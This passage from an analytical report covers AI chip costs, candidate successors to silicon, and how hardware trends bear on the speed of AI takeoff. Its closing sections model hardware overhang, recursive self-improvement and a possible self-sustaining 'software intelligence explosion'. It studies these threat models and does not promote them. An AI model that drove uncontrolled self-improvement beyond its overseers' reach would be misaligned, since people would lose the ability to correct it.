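- **Period.** The 49 percent covers only three years of uneven growth.

### Who keeps the margin

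Google's and Amazon's chips look far cheaper than Nvidia's. The figures below are Epoch AI's for late 2025, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Price used |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.8 | Sale price |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 | Sale price |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 | Cost to Amazon |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 | Cost to Google |

Epoch AI warns that the prices are not comparable, because Nvidia's include its profit, while Google's and Amazon's exclude what those companies earn by renting out their chips. Judging by production costs, this difference seems to explain the whole gap. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (Josh You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the cost of making Nvidia's B200 at about $6,000. At that price, the B200 would score nearly 10 in the table, well above both rivals. The paper also cites an estimate that Amazon pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2,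 which is two-thirds as fast as an H100, a chip that sells for more than $20,000.

Epoch AI's figures imply a sale price of about $37,000 for the GB200, whose processor is closely related to the B200. That is about six times the estimated production cost, though that cost excludes what Nvidia spends on design and software. Epoch AI also estimates that the components of AI chips from four designers cost about $53 billion in 2025. Its price series implies that buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year, though the two figures cover somewhat different sets of chips.

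A price war could therefore raise price-performance sharply without any technical advance. Cutting the GB200's price to its production cost would raise performance per dollar about sixfold, equal to four and a half years of progress at 49 percent a year. Nvidia has no reason to cut that far while demand exceeds supply. The H100's price fell only from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Production costs can also rise, because high-bandwidth memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip and memory has been in short supply.

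Many developers rent chips instead of buying them. A simple estimate of the rent is

rent per hour = purchase price / [hours of use × (1 − profit share)].

Where Epoch AI's 2023 study had no sale price for a chip, it used rental prices and subtracted an assumed 40 percent profit for the cloud provider. It spread purchase prices over two years. On those assumptions, a $26,000 H100 would rent for about $2.50 an hour, before electricity and the rest of the server. But Epoch AI's overview reports that developers were still training leading models on a typical chip almost four years after its release. Spreading the price over 3.9 years roughly halves the rent, to about $1.30 an hour.

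Rents can also move much faster than purchase prices. An owner who has already paid for a chip gains from any rent above the running cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that draws 1,000 watts uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour, so in a glut rents could fall a long way before owners switched their chips off. In a shortage, rents can rise above what the purchase price would suggest.

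### Peak speed and memory bandwidth

All of these price comparisons use peak speeds, which chips rarely reach. Epoch AI's 2023 study puts typical use in AI training at 20 to 70 percent of peak. Better software that took a developer from 20 to 70 percent would give the same gain as about three years of hardware progress at 49 percent a year.

The usual reason for falling short is that data arrive too slowly. A simple model of the limit is

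achieved speed = the lower of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, an H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. To do 990 trillion operations in that second, it has to perform about 300 on every byte.

Training usually reuses data often enough to keep the chip busy, but generating text for one user does not. With a typical language model, the chip reads the weights from memory for every token (a word or part of a word) and does two operations with each weight. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte and reaches about 0.3 percent of its peak speed. When it serves hundreds of users together, it can use each weight hundreds of times per read. GPUs therefore produce the most total output when they serve many users at once, according to Tom's Hardware.

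Shorter numbers can speed up text generation even if the multipliers are idle, because the chip has fewer bytes to read from memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 billion bytes at 16 bits. Nvidia's H200 reads 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so it could read the whole model about 34 times a second and generate at most about 34 tokens a second for a single user. At 8 bits, the limit doubles to about 69.

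Peak speed also doesn't capture the H200's improvement over the H100. The H200 has the same processor but more and faster memory. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from a venture capital firm, it generates up to 1.9 times as much text with a 70-billion-weight model. Its memory bandwidth is only 1.4 times as high, so the rest of the gain probably comes from the larger memory, which lets it serve more users at once. Epoch AI's price series treats the two chips as one, so it leaves out this improvement.

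Over longer periods, growth in peak speed has overstated progress for work limited by memory bandwidth. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, memory bandwidth doubled about every four years while 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3, so the number of operations a chip could do for each byte it moved to or from memory doubled about every five and a half years. Work that could not use each byte for more operations sped up only as fast as memory bandwidth grew.

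More recently the bias may have reversed. In 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance (speed at running trained models) that accounts for memory and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, but their ratio implies that each unit of peak speed became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents.

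## Candidate successors to today's chip technology

Ordinary computing has a minimum energy cost. When a circuit erases a bit of information, it releases heat of at least

energy = kT × ln(2)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times as much. But an operation erases many bits, and a transistor that ran near the limit would make constant errors, so the practical room for improvement is much smaller.

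### How far silicon could still go

Nearly all present chips use CMOS, a silicon transistor technology. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated its energy limit by adding up two costs, switching the transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

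| Quantity, for one 4-bit operation | Assumed range | Middle of the range (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules |
| Transistors switched | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wires charged | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 49 nanometres |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ farads |
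| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.24 volts |

With the middle values, the two amounts of energy are each about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random from the ranges and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. That is about 207 times the efficiency of an H100, if a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one.

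The estimate of a 207-fold remaining gain is rough. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The estimate also depends on the number format. Nvidia's GB300 does about 1.1 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, and the same limit leaves a gain of about 440-fold over that chip. GPU energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years from the H100's release in 2022.

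Because chips need electricity, a limit on their energy efficiency also limits how cheap computation can get. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 that cost $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If chips were free and ran at the CMOS limit, and electricity prices stayed the same, computation would be about 2,300 times cheaper than on that H100. If price-performance improved by 49 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI found for recent AI chips, it would reach that level in about 19 years.

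These limits apply only to conventional digital silicon. The estimate excludes engineered nanomaterials, spin-based and optical devices, analogue circuits, computing inside memory, and reversible logic. Each of the main candidates to succeed CMOS is an attempt to avoid at least one of the estimate's assumptions.

### New materials for the same switch

The most conservative candidates keep the transistor and replace the silicon in its channel, the part that carries the current. A thin channel is easier to shut off, so it leaks less. But electrons move poorly through silicon only a few nanometres thick. Two-dimensional semiconductors, such as molybdenum disulfide, still conduct well in layers less than a nanometre thick. Carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms, have a similar advantage.

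Carbon nanotube transistors could be about ten times as energy-efficient as silicon ones, and faster, according to MIT News. Defects are the main obstacle. In 2019, MIT researchers demonstrated a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, and a year later MIT News reported that commercial factories could make such transistors on standard 200-millimetre wafers. An H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, over five million times as many as the MIT processor.

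Two-dimensional chips are at a similar stage. In 2025 researchers in Shanghai published RV32-WUJI, a 32-bit processor with about 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors. *Chips in the Flatland*, a review by Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues (2026), reports that it handles one bit per clock cycle, so a 32-bit operation takes 32 cycles. Another recent chip has about 2,000 transistors of two complementary types, as in silicon CMOS. This design greatly reduces its power use, but the chip can carry out only one kind of instruction.

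Trakarnvanich and colleagues propose a test for whether these materials have overtaken silicon. At a gate length below 10 nanometres, the new transistors would have to match or beat silicon on at least three of five measures, such as current and leakage control, in a sample large enough to show how much the transistors vary. They say no published demonstration has passed, because the best results come from single exceptional devices.

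Manufacturing of two-dimensional transistors is improving. In June 2026 the research centre imec, the equipment maker ASML and the chip maker TSMC announced that they had made both types on 300-millimetre wafers, with gates 50 nanometres apart. That spacing is only about the same as in present silicon, which Ho and colleagues put at 48 nanometres. James (2026), in *Post-silicon era gets closer*, reports that 94 percent of the transistors worked. A transistor counted as working if its maximum current was more than 100,000 times its minimum, according to 聯合新聞網's *ASML、台積電與imec三方合作推進2D材料電晶體開發* (2026).

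A 94 percent success rate is good for a laboratory but far too low for a processor. If faults are independent, a circuit of just 100 such transistors has a 0.2 percent chance of having no faulty ones. Fewer than one transistor in a billion can be faulty if half of all billion-transistor chips are to have no faults.

Peer-reviewed work in 2026 addressed narrower problems. Researchers at Stanford and Chalmers made transistors with channels only 25 nanometres wide that worked as well as much wider ones, according to ETN's *Ruotsalaistutkijat kavensivat transistorikanavan 25 nanometriin*. A Taiwanese team that included TSMC researchers added a very thin insulator without slowing the electrons much, according to DonanımHaber's *Araştırmacılar, 2D yarı iletkenlerde önemli bir darboğazı aşmayı başardı*. Claims about finished chips are much bolder. CNews's *В России появилась технология производства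 транзисторов в чипах без кремния* (2026) quotes a Russian researcher who expects energy savings of "hundreds of times", though he was describing a possibility rather than a measured result.

### Spin-based devices and the benchmarks

Spin-based devices store a bit in the direction of a magnet instead of in an electric charge. The magnet keeps its direction without power, so an idle circuit need not waste energy. However, reversing the magnet takes much longer than switching a transistor.

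To compare such proposals with CMOS, researchers calculate how each would perform in a standard circuit. *Device and Architecture Outlook for Beyond CMOS Switches* (Bernstein, Cavin and colleagues, 2010) gave early results, but the teams behind the devices had made widely different assumptions. *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking* (Nikonov and Young, 2013) applied the same assumptions to every device. The table shows some of their results for a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers, with high-performance CMOS set to 1. In the last column, every circuit is limited to 10 watts per square centimetre.

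| Device | Delay | Energy per addition | Additions per second per unit area, with limited power |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance CMOS | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low-power CMOS | 370 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Tunnelling transistor, two semiconductors | 1.6 | 0.24 | 2.1 |
| Tunnelling transistor, graphene | 3.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Spin transistor | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Spin-wave device | 140 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Spin majority gate | 450 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
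| All-spin logic | 310 | 8.4 | 0.1 |

Only one of the 15 devices in the study did more work than high-performance CMOS with the same area and power. In that device, electrons tunnel through an energy barrier instead of climbing over it, which lets the device switch at a lower voltage. Its 2.1-fold advantage equals about two years of progress at 49 percent a year. The advantage may not be real, because Nikonov and Young didn't expect their figures to be accurate to within a factor of two. They also assumed every device would work as intended, but real tunnelling transistors have mostly carried too little current to match the calculations.

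The spin-wave device is 140 times slower than CMOS but remains competitive because its adder takes up a thirtieth of the area. This result assumes that a voltage, rather than a current, can reverse the magnets. In a 2015 follow-up, Young and Nikonov again found that tunnelling transistors were the leading low-power option and that magnets were limited by their switching speed.

*Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications* (Pan and Naeemi, 2017) updated the comparison with more realistic models. The original version of all-spin logic came out worse than before, and several tunnelling transistors came out better. The paper dropped three of the devices in the table (the graphene tunnelling transistor, the spin transistor and the spin majority gate) as uncompetitive and largely abandoned by researchers.

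They also modelled the devices in a simple kind of neural network, where the spin devices could beat CMOS. A neuron adds up many inputs, and a single magnet can do this directly, whereas an analogue electronic version needs an amplifier. So a device that makes a poor adder may still be useful in a different circuit. But this result is also a calculation, and the network recalls stored patterns, a much simpler task than running a modern language model.

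### Superconductors, light and analogue memory

A superconducting circuit carries current without resistance. Its switch, the Josephson junction, uses roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each time it switches, but typical circuits must run at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. An ideal refrigerator would need about 70 joules of work to remove each joule of heat at that temperature, and real ones need several hundred. If the refrigerator needs 500, each switching operation uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules in total, about the same as the most efficient CMOS gates in Ho and colleagues' list.

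Junctions that switch more gradually can use far less energy. In 2021 Christopher Ayala and his colleagues in Yokohama reported a 4-bit processor with more than 20,000 junctions, each of which used about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per operation. Even including cooling, that would be less than a hundredth of the energy the CMOS gates use. The obstacle is that junctions are typically around a micrometre across, so large memories would take up far too much space.

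Photonic processors do arithmetic with light. A component that lets through 30 percent of the light multiplies a signal by 0.3, and a detector adds up the signals that reach it. The arithmetic uses very little energy, but converting numbers into light and back uses more. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, the company Lightmatter described a processor that ran several standard neural networks almost as accurately as digital chips. It did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power, about 40 percent fewer operations per joule than an H100. Microsoft researchers described a small optical computer in *Nature* the same year. They estimated that a larger version could be more than a hundred times as efficient as a GPU, but they haven't measured this.

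Analogue in-memory computing avoids moving a network's weights. Each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. Applying a voltage to a cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance. The currents from a column of cells add up in a shared wire, so the array multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers in one step.

Noise is the main difficulty. Each extra bit of precision requires halving the noise relative to the signal, which takes about four times as much energy when the noise comes from heat. Going from 4 bits to 8 would therefore multiply the energy by about 256. Developers can avoid some of this extra energy use by repeating a rough calculation and correcting its error each time. In 2025 a team at Peking University used this method to solve equations to 24-bit precision, and reported in *Nature Electronics* that the approach could be about 100 times as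 energy-efficient as digital processors. The demonstration used matrices of only 16 by 16 numbers, so the efficiency of a full-sized system is still a projection.

### Reversible, thermodynamic and quantum computing

Erasing a bit uses energy, but a computer doesn't have to erase bits. When an ordinary AND gate outputs 0, its inputs could have been any of three combinations, so information has been lost. A reversible gate keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), reversible logic in circuits that recycle their energy is the only way around the Landauer limit.

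Recycling energy takes time. If a circuit with resistance R and capacitance C charges evenly over a time t much longer than RC, then

energy lost = (RC / t) × C × V²

so running ten times slower saves 90 percent of the energy. But the owner then needs ten times as many chips to do the same work. At the H100's prices, hardware would cost $300,000 instead of $30,000 to save $2,700 of electricity. Reversible computing therefore makes economic sense only if chips become much cheaper relative to power. The company Vaire Computing said in 2025 that a test chip had recovered some of the energy in its arithmetic circuits, which is a company claim about small circuits rather than a processor.

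Thermodynamic computing uses circuits whose voltages fluctuate with heat or added noise to directly produce the random samples that some AI methods need in large numbers. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, the company Normal Computing used a circuit of eight connected cells to draw random samples and invert small matrices. Another company, Extropic, claimed that its design could generate simple images with about one ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU uses. That figure comes from modelling small networks, and developers would have to redesign their AI models around the hardware.

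Quantum computers can be far faster than ordinary ones, but only on problems with the right structure, such as simulating molecules or factoring large numbers. The best quantum method for searching N unsorted possibilities needs about 0.8 × √N steps, or 800,000 steps for a trillion possibilities. An ordinary chip that checks a billion possibilities a second would search the same trillion in about 17 minutes. To match it, a quantum computer would have to complete each step in just over a millisecond, and each step includes a full check plus error correction.

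In October 2025 Google reported in *Nature* that its Willow quantum chip had run a physics calculation about 13,000 times as fast as it estimated the Frontier supercomputer could. For that task, the gain would count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, but it doesn't affect the price of the matrix arithmetic in neural networks.

### Why cheaper arithmetic saves so little

Many of the boldest claims are about arithmetic alone. Amdahl's law applies to energy as well as time. If arithmetic uses 30 percent of a system's energy and a new device cuts that part 100-fold, the total falls to

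0.70 + 0.30/100 = 0.703

of its old value, an improvement of only about 1.4-fold. Even free arithmetic would save no more than 30 percent.

It is plausible that arithmetic accounts for 30 percent of the energy. By Ho and colleagues' figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading a 16-bit number from DRAM takes about 80. If nothing else used energy, arithmetic's share would be 30 percent when the chip used each number it read about 230 times. The share would be far smaller with less reuse, as when a language model writes text for one person.

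The effect on cost is smaller still. Electricity makes up about a tenth of the H100's five-year cost, so a 1.4-fold saving in energy reduces the total by less than 3 percent. Energy savings are worth more to a company that can't get enough power, because it can then run about 40 percent more computing on the same supply.

### What a jump would need

A successor would bring a jump in price-performance only if it entered the market well ahead of the best existing chips, which will keep improving while engineers develop it. If those chips improve by 49 percent a year, a technology that takes ten years to reach the market would need 54 times the price-performance of today's best chips to match the record when it arrives, and about 2,900 times to count as a ten-year discontinuity. Both figures would be lower if ordinary chips improved more slowly.

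Silicon is still improving. In June 2026 IBM presented a design that stacks transistors, with nearly twice the density of its 2021 research chip. Evertiq's *IBM debuts ‘world’s first’ sub-1 nanometer chip technology* (2026) reports that IBM projects up to 50 percent more performance or 70 percent better energy efficiency. So far, IBM has demonstrated a working inverter, one of the simplest logic circuits.

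The gains also have to hold for complete, useful workloads once memory, data conversion and cooling are counted. None of the demonstrations above ran a large language model more cheaply than a current GPU.

Mass production is another hurdle. Mondo's *100 milijardi tranzistora na površini ljudskog nokta* reports that IBM expects its new design to take about five years to reach mass production, and that Rapidus, IBM's Japanese partner, plans large-scale production of the 2021 technology only in late 2027. Rapidus is a new manufacturer, so a six-year delay may be longer than usual. But both designs are still silicon, and nanotubes and two-dimensional materials need new factory processes. Photonic, analogue and reversible chips can use many existing ones.

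Developers would also need software. They took several years to adopt shorter number formats, which changed far less about how a program runs than a new chip technology would. For two-dimensional chips, Trakarnvanich and colleagues say that even basic design software is missing, because there are no industrial-grade equations to predict how the transistors behave in a circuit.

### Whether AI could shorten the wait

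AI could help most with the missing software. Researchers already train neural networks to predict the behaviour of two-dimensional transistors from measurements, and Google has used machine learning to lay out parts of its TPUs since about 2020. More capable systems could search for materials, design circuits and rewrite programs for unfamiliar hardware. If design and simulation take up four years of a ten-year project and AI makes them ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 years. Existing chips would improve 13-fold before the project finished, instead of 54-fold, so the successor would need a much smaller improvement over today's chips to compete.

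But that example leaves six years of work that AI speeds up less. A wafer can take about three months to pass through a leading factory, and engineers discover many defects only by making and testing wafers. Trakarnvanich and colleagues report that one two-dimensional processor with just 120 transistors took about 130 batches to perfect, even with an algorithm guiding what to try next. Reliability tests take weeks or months, and new factories take years to build.

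AI could reduce the number of batches by choosing better experiments, and robots could run more experiments in parallel. The same tools would also help designers of ordinary silicon, so any successor would have to outperform better silicon chips. On balance, AI is therefore likely to favour technologies that existing factories can already make, since better design and software could improve them without waiting for a new production line.

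## What smooth hardware trends imply about the speed of AI takeoff

The hardware record alone doesn't show that AI takeoff would be gradual. Price-performance has improved fairly smoothly since 1945, apart from market shocks such as the recent memory shortage. One argument for a gradual takeoff is that an AI system's abilities depend on how much compute its developers use, so those abilities should also rise without jumps. But developers can also change their budgets and algorithms, and a small gain in ability can have a large effect.

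The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano have argued for gradual change, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has argued for abrupt change. They disagree much more about algorithms and their effects than about the price of chips. Christiano would call a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that slow takeoff would be dramatic, since doubling in four years means growing 19 percent a year. Christiano also gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of their debate.

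### What cheaper hardware adds to training compute

Leaving aside idle time, the compute that goes into training a model is

training compute = spending on chips × performance per dollar × training time

These factors multiply, so the logarithms of their growth rates add up to the total. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. If price-performance grows 37 percent a year, its share of that growth is

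ln(1.37) / ln(5) = 0.315 / 1.609 = 20 percent.

At 30 percent a year, the share would be 16 percent. At the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI found for recent AI chips, it would be 25 percent.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.37-fold | 20% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | 26% |
| Spending on chips (the remainder) | 2.4-fold | 54% |
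| Training compute | 5-fold | 100% |

The figure for training time comes from Epoch AI's analysis of frontier models since 2018. Training compute for those models grew somewhat more slowly, at 4.2-fold a year. The analysis attributes this growth to faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer training runs. Faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth, but they also tend to cost more, so part of their contribution comes from higher spending.

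Spending on AI compute can jump even when hardware prices change smoothly, as xAI's Colossus cluster showed. A developer that spends ten times as much on its next training run gains as much compute as seven years of improvement in price-performance would bring. A tenfold jump in price-performance would equal only 1.4 years of the recent growth in training compute.

Neither spending nor training time can keep growing this fast for long. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats runs of more than a year as unlikely, and runs that start at 100 days and lengthen 1.53-fold a year would reach that length in three years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and two more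 years at that rate would take it from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion.

If spending growth fell to 20 percent a year and training runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow by a factor of only 1.6 a year, and better price-performance would account for nearly two-thirds of that growth. Smooth hardware trends would therefore constrain a takeoff much more after the spending boom than during it.

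### Algorithms multiply the hardware

Developers also find ways to get the same ability from less compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Multiplying it by training compute gives

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute.

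If algorithmic efficiency triples every year while training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the share of that growth that comes from price-performance falls to about 12 percent.

But the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of threefold a year for pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns from text, and tenfold for the whole training process. They also cite a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that found 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models.

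This dependence on scale can make a single invention look like years of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. If the transformer's advantage is ten times as large in big models as in small ones, a developer who switches to it and then only builds bigger models will appear to make a further tenfold gain in algorithms without improving them further. The post estimates that, excluding the transformer and better training data, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or roughly 30 percent a year, which is no faster than hardware has improved.

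Even on this sceptical view, hardware accounts for only part of the fall in costs. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and seven years later a model called nanochat matched it for $73. The post suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the chips, and 8-fold from better data. On a logarithmic scale, the hardware share is 28 percent. The breakdown is a guess by a writer who claims no expertise in training language models, but if hardware contributed sixfold, other improvements must account for the remaining hundredfold.

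The cost of using a trained model has fallen even faster. Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Hardware that improved 37 percent a year would need 7 to 22 years to match one year of those savings. The post attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Because distillation passes existing abilities to models that cost less to run, these price falls don't show that the best models improved as quickly.

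In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argues that AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning, because most innovation consists of many small improvements, with an occasional larger one. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, fits this pattern. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of 4.4 percent each.

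Algorithmic gains at the leading companies may be less even. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that developers often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold, and occasionally 10-fold. A tenfold gain in algorithms equals seven years of hardware progress, and a developer could use it without buying more chips. If algorithms do improve smoothly, it is because good ideas tend to be small and numerous, and we can't infer from past chip prices whether that will continue.

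### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when computers already in use could run far more capable AI than anyone has built. If someone then finds an algorithm that makes such AI possible, AI capabilities can rise as fast as developers can install the new software.

If a new algorithm needed 100 H100s to do the work of one skilled researcher, the two largest known AI sites, with the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s, could run 21,000 such researchers. If it needed only one chip, they could run 2.1 million. Either could happen even if chip prices had followed a smooth trend until then.

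Steady hardware growth can even make AI takeoff more abrupt. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that AI computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a discovery that came five years later would have almost 120 times as much hardware available from the start.

A milder overhang follows every large training run, because the developer can use the same machines to run copies of the finished model. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A model with a trillion weights needs about two trillion operations per token, so the same number of operations could produce about 250 trillion tokens. That is enough for about 580,000 copies to each write 50 tokens a second for 100 days. Limited memory bandwidth would reduce the number of copies considerably, but a company could still go from none to a great many within days.

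It is less clear whether a large overhang exists today. Developers are short of chips, and their current methods keep improving with more compute, so they have little hardware to spare. A large overhang would require an algorithm much more efficient than today's.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that such algorithms exist is human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery, but only humans build nuclear plants and spacecraft. He concludes that a small change in design can bring a very broad gain in ability. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can. He therefore expects developers to find a weak version of any valuable general ability before a strong one.

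The reply weakens the analogy but leaves open how much time would separate the two versions. Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system has a slightly weaker predecessor, but notes that it might be only hours or months older. Christiano's conclusion holds only if the weaker version also arrives early enough to change the economy.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests one way the gap could be short. Its author expects a future kind of AI that needs little training data and little compute. If researchers usually get close to the best implementation of an idea soon after finding it, such a system could improve very quickly from its first working version. The author takes the modest gains since the transformer as some support for this view, but warns that the analogy is weak evidence.

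### When AI improves its own algorithms

AI can also help find better algorithms, which make AI more capable and therefore better at finding further improvements. This software feedback loop could run on a fixed stock of hardware. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers went from using chatbots for short code snippets to using agents that write and edit whole files, so some feedback already exists. The speed of takeoff depends on how strong that feedback is.

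Suppose that growth in staff and computers alone would make algorithms improve at a rate *g*, and that feedback adds a share *s* of whatever the total growth turns out to be. Then

growth = *g* + *s* × growth, so growth = *g* / (1 − *s*).

Feedback doubles the long-run growth rate when *s* is 0.5, multiplies it by five when *s* is 0.8, and by twenty when *s* is 0.95. When *s* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even if developers add no more staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

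Yudkowsky uses nuclear fission to show how much can depend on a small change near a threshold. The reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, but if each is 1.001 times as large, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it, but the move from one to the other could still be very fast.

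Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop as the product of three quantities:

*s* = return to research × gain in research per index point × index points per unit of ln(effective compute)

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI into one scale. The return to research is set at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling every year. In Epoch's data, multiplying compute by about 2.7 (one unit of its natural logarithm) adds about 6.5 index points. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more index point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

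To see how close AI is to that threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models released since the start of February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.8, which are 16 points apart. Early studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent per point, which puts *s* at about 0.56. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

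The conclusion could easily change. The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, and a lower figure would mean a weaker loop. But the 9 percent is an average over the whole period. If the entire gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent rate would be 17 percent, which is above the threshold.

The threshold depends on the disputed pace of algorithmic progress. With research effort still tripling every year, the threshold would be 42 percent if algorithmic efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year and 7 percent if it grew tenfold. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

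Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the same possibility in 2025, calling it a "software intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues cite their work as evidence that past returns to algorithmic research were too low for self-sustaining acceleration unless AI's own contribution adds to them. Whether acceleration sustains itself therefore depends mainly on how much better AI becomes at research, which is also the quantity we have the least data on.

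### Why experiments need chips

A common reply to the software argument is that researchers need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. If automated researchers have to wait for the same chips, hardware limits how fast they can improve AI software.

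How tight this limit is depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. In one simple case,

research output = √(researchers × experimental compute)

and a hundredfold increase in researchers on fixed hardware raises output tenfold. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, extra researchers add nothing once the chips are busy. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate which case is closer to the truth from changes in the relative prices of staff and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

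Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they pay off. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

ability = (the lower of *A* and *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If both are 10, ability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 leaves it at 100, while doubling *T* as well takes it to 400. Algorithms may have developed this dependence on scale only because researchers expected ever more compute, however. With a fixed supply, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

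Each part of training can also improve only so much. If software already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, better code can at most double its speed. As in Amdahl's law, the parts that don't improve limit the total gain. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that AI could bring growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until it reaches a part of the work that AI can't yet improve.

The NanoGPT speedrun offers a small test of this. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily. By a very uncertain estimate, human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each further 1 percent of speed. The agents contributed little, and their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that picks only the low-hanging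 fruit. A single contest can't show how well agents do on research that people have explored less.

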